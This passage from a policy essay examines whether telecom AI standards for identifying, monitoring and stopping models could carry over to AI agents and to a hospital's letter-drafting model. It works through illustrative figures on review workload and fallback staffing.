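A common format would not make agents safe by itself, since an agent can send a correctly formatted order to pay the wrong person. But the need to connect could help enforce other rules. A bank could accept only agents that state whom they represent, show their spending limit and obey a standard message to stop, so developers would have to add these features before their agents could deal with the bank. O-RAN's platform already does a simple version of this when it checks an rApp's identity and permissions before letting it use a model.

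Standards for how AI agents are identified, authorized and stopped would be the most promising place for the AI Partnership Project to start. Their effectiveness would still depend on the incentives of whoever receives an agent's message. A bank that has to refund stolen money has more reason to turn away an unidentified agent than a shop that profits from every order.

### Applicability, monitoring and fallback outside telecoms

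The rules for AI models in phones are a harder test of whether the telecom method can work elsewhere. Under these rules, a phone reports whether its model suits the conditions, the base station monitors the model's predictions, and the network switches back to a conventional method if the predictions are poor. Suppose a hospital wanted the same protection for a general-purpose model that drafts discharge letters to patients' family doctors. The figures below are invented.

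For the first step, the hospital's software would describe the task, including the language, the type of patient and the length of the medical record. It would then need a reliable answer about whether the model was suitable. A phone can check a short list of settings, but nobody can list everything that might affect a medical letter. The model's own answer would be weak evidence, because models can be confidently wrong about their abilities. It would be better for the developer to publish the uses it had tested and for separate software to compare each request with that list.

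Some developers already publish model cards, which describe a model's tests and limitations. Mueller and Yoo note that these vary widely and often lack the detail other companies need. A standards body could define a common format fairly easily. Getting developers to fill it in honestly would be harder, because they lose sales if they list few approved uses and take on more legal risk if they list many. The hospital could enforce the list through its contract. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission could also act against a false declaration, as it has against companies that exaggerated what their AI could do. Neither the hospital nor the commission could enforce a declaration the developer never made, so a law or a group of large customers would have to require one.

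Monitoring would be much slower than in a mobile network. A base station can check a prediction within seconds by measuring the beams. Checking a letter requires someone who understands both the letter and the patient's record to compare them. If the hospital produces 1,000 letters a day and doctors check 5% of them for ten minutes each, the checks take more than eight hours of doctors' time a day.

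Even then, the doctors would take a long time to notice a change. Suppose an update to the model doubles the share of letters with serious errors from 2% to 4%. Over two weeks, the doctors would expect to find 28 bad letters instead of 14, enough to tell the two rates apart fairly reliably. By then the model would have written about 560 bad letters, and the doctors would have caught only 28 of them.

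The hospital could reduce the delay by checking more letters after each update, but only if the developer announced its updates. It could also have a second model check every letter, although the two models might miss the same errors. The developer could more easily see a pattern across hundreds of hospitals. Mueller and Yoo suggest a standard procedure for reporting flaws to the developer and to other affected users, which would be useful in any monitoring standard. Each hospital would have to enforce its own checks, since skipping them would not stop other products from connecting, and a health regulator could require them.

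The last step, in which the hospital stops using the model, may be harder than it is for a base station. A base station keeps its conventional methods anyway to serve older phones, but the hospital has no similar reason to keep enough doctors free to write letters. If each letter takes 15 minutes by hand, 1,000 letters take 250 hours, or the full working day of about 31 doctors. After several years of relying on the model, the hospital might not have those hours available.

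A fallback standard would therefore have to cover the organisation as well as the software. The hospital might have to rehearse a day without the model each year, or decide in advance which letters doctors would write first. It could also return to an earlier version of the model if the developer agreed to keep one running. A health regulator could enforce the rehearsals and a contract could secure the earlier version, but a technical standards body could do neither.

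The sequence also assumes that whoever sees a bad result wants the model to stop. The hospital does, but a criminal who uses the same model to write fraudulent messages wants it to keep working, and so would not declare the use or switch to a fallback. The developer could watch for such uses and close the account, unless it had published the model's weights, since the criminal could then run a copy that the developer cannot see. 3GPP's sequence has no step for this problem because the phone's user and the operator both want accurate beam predictions.
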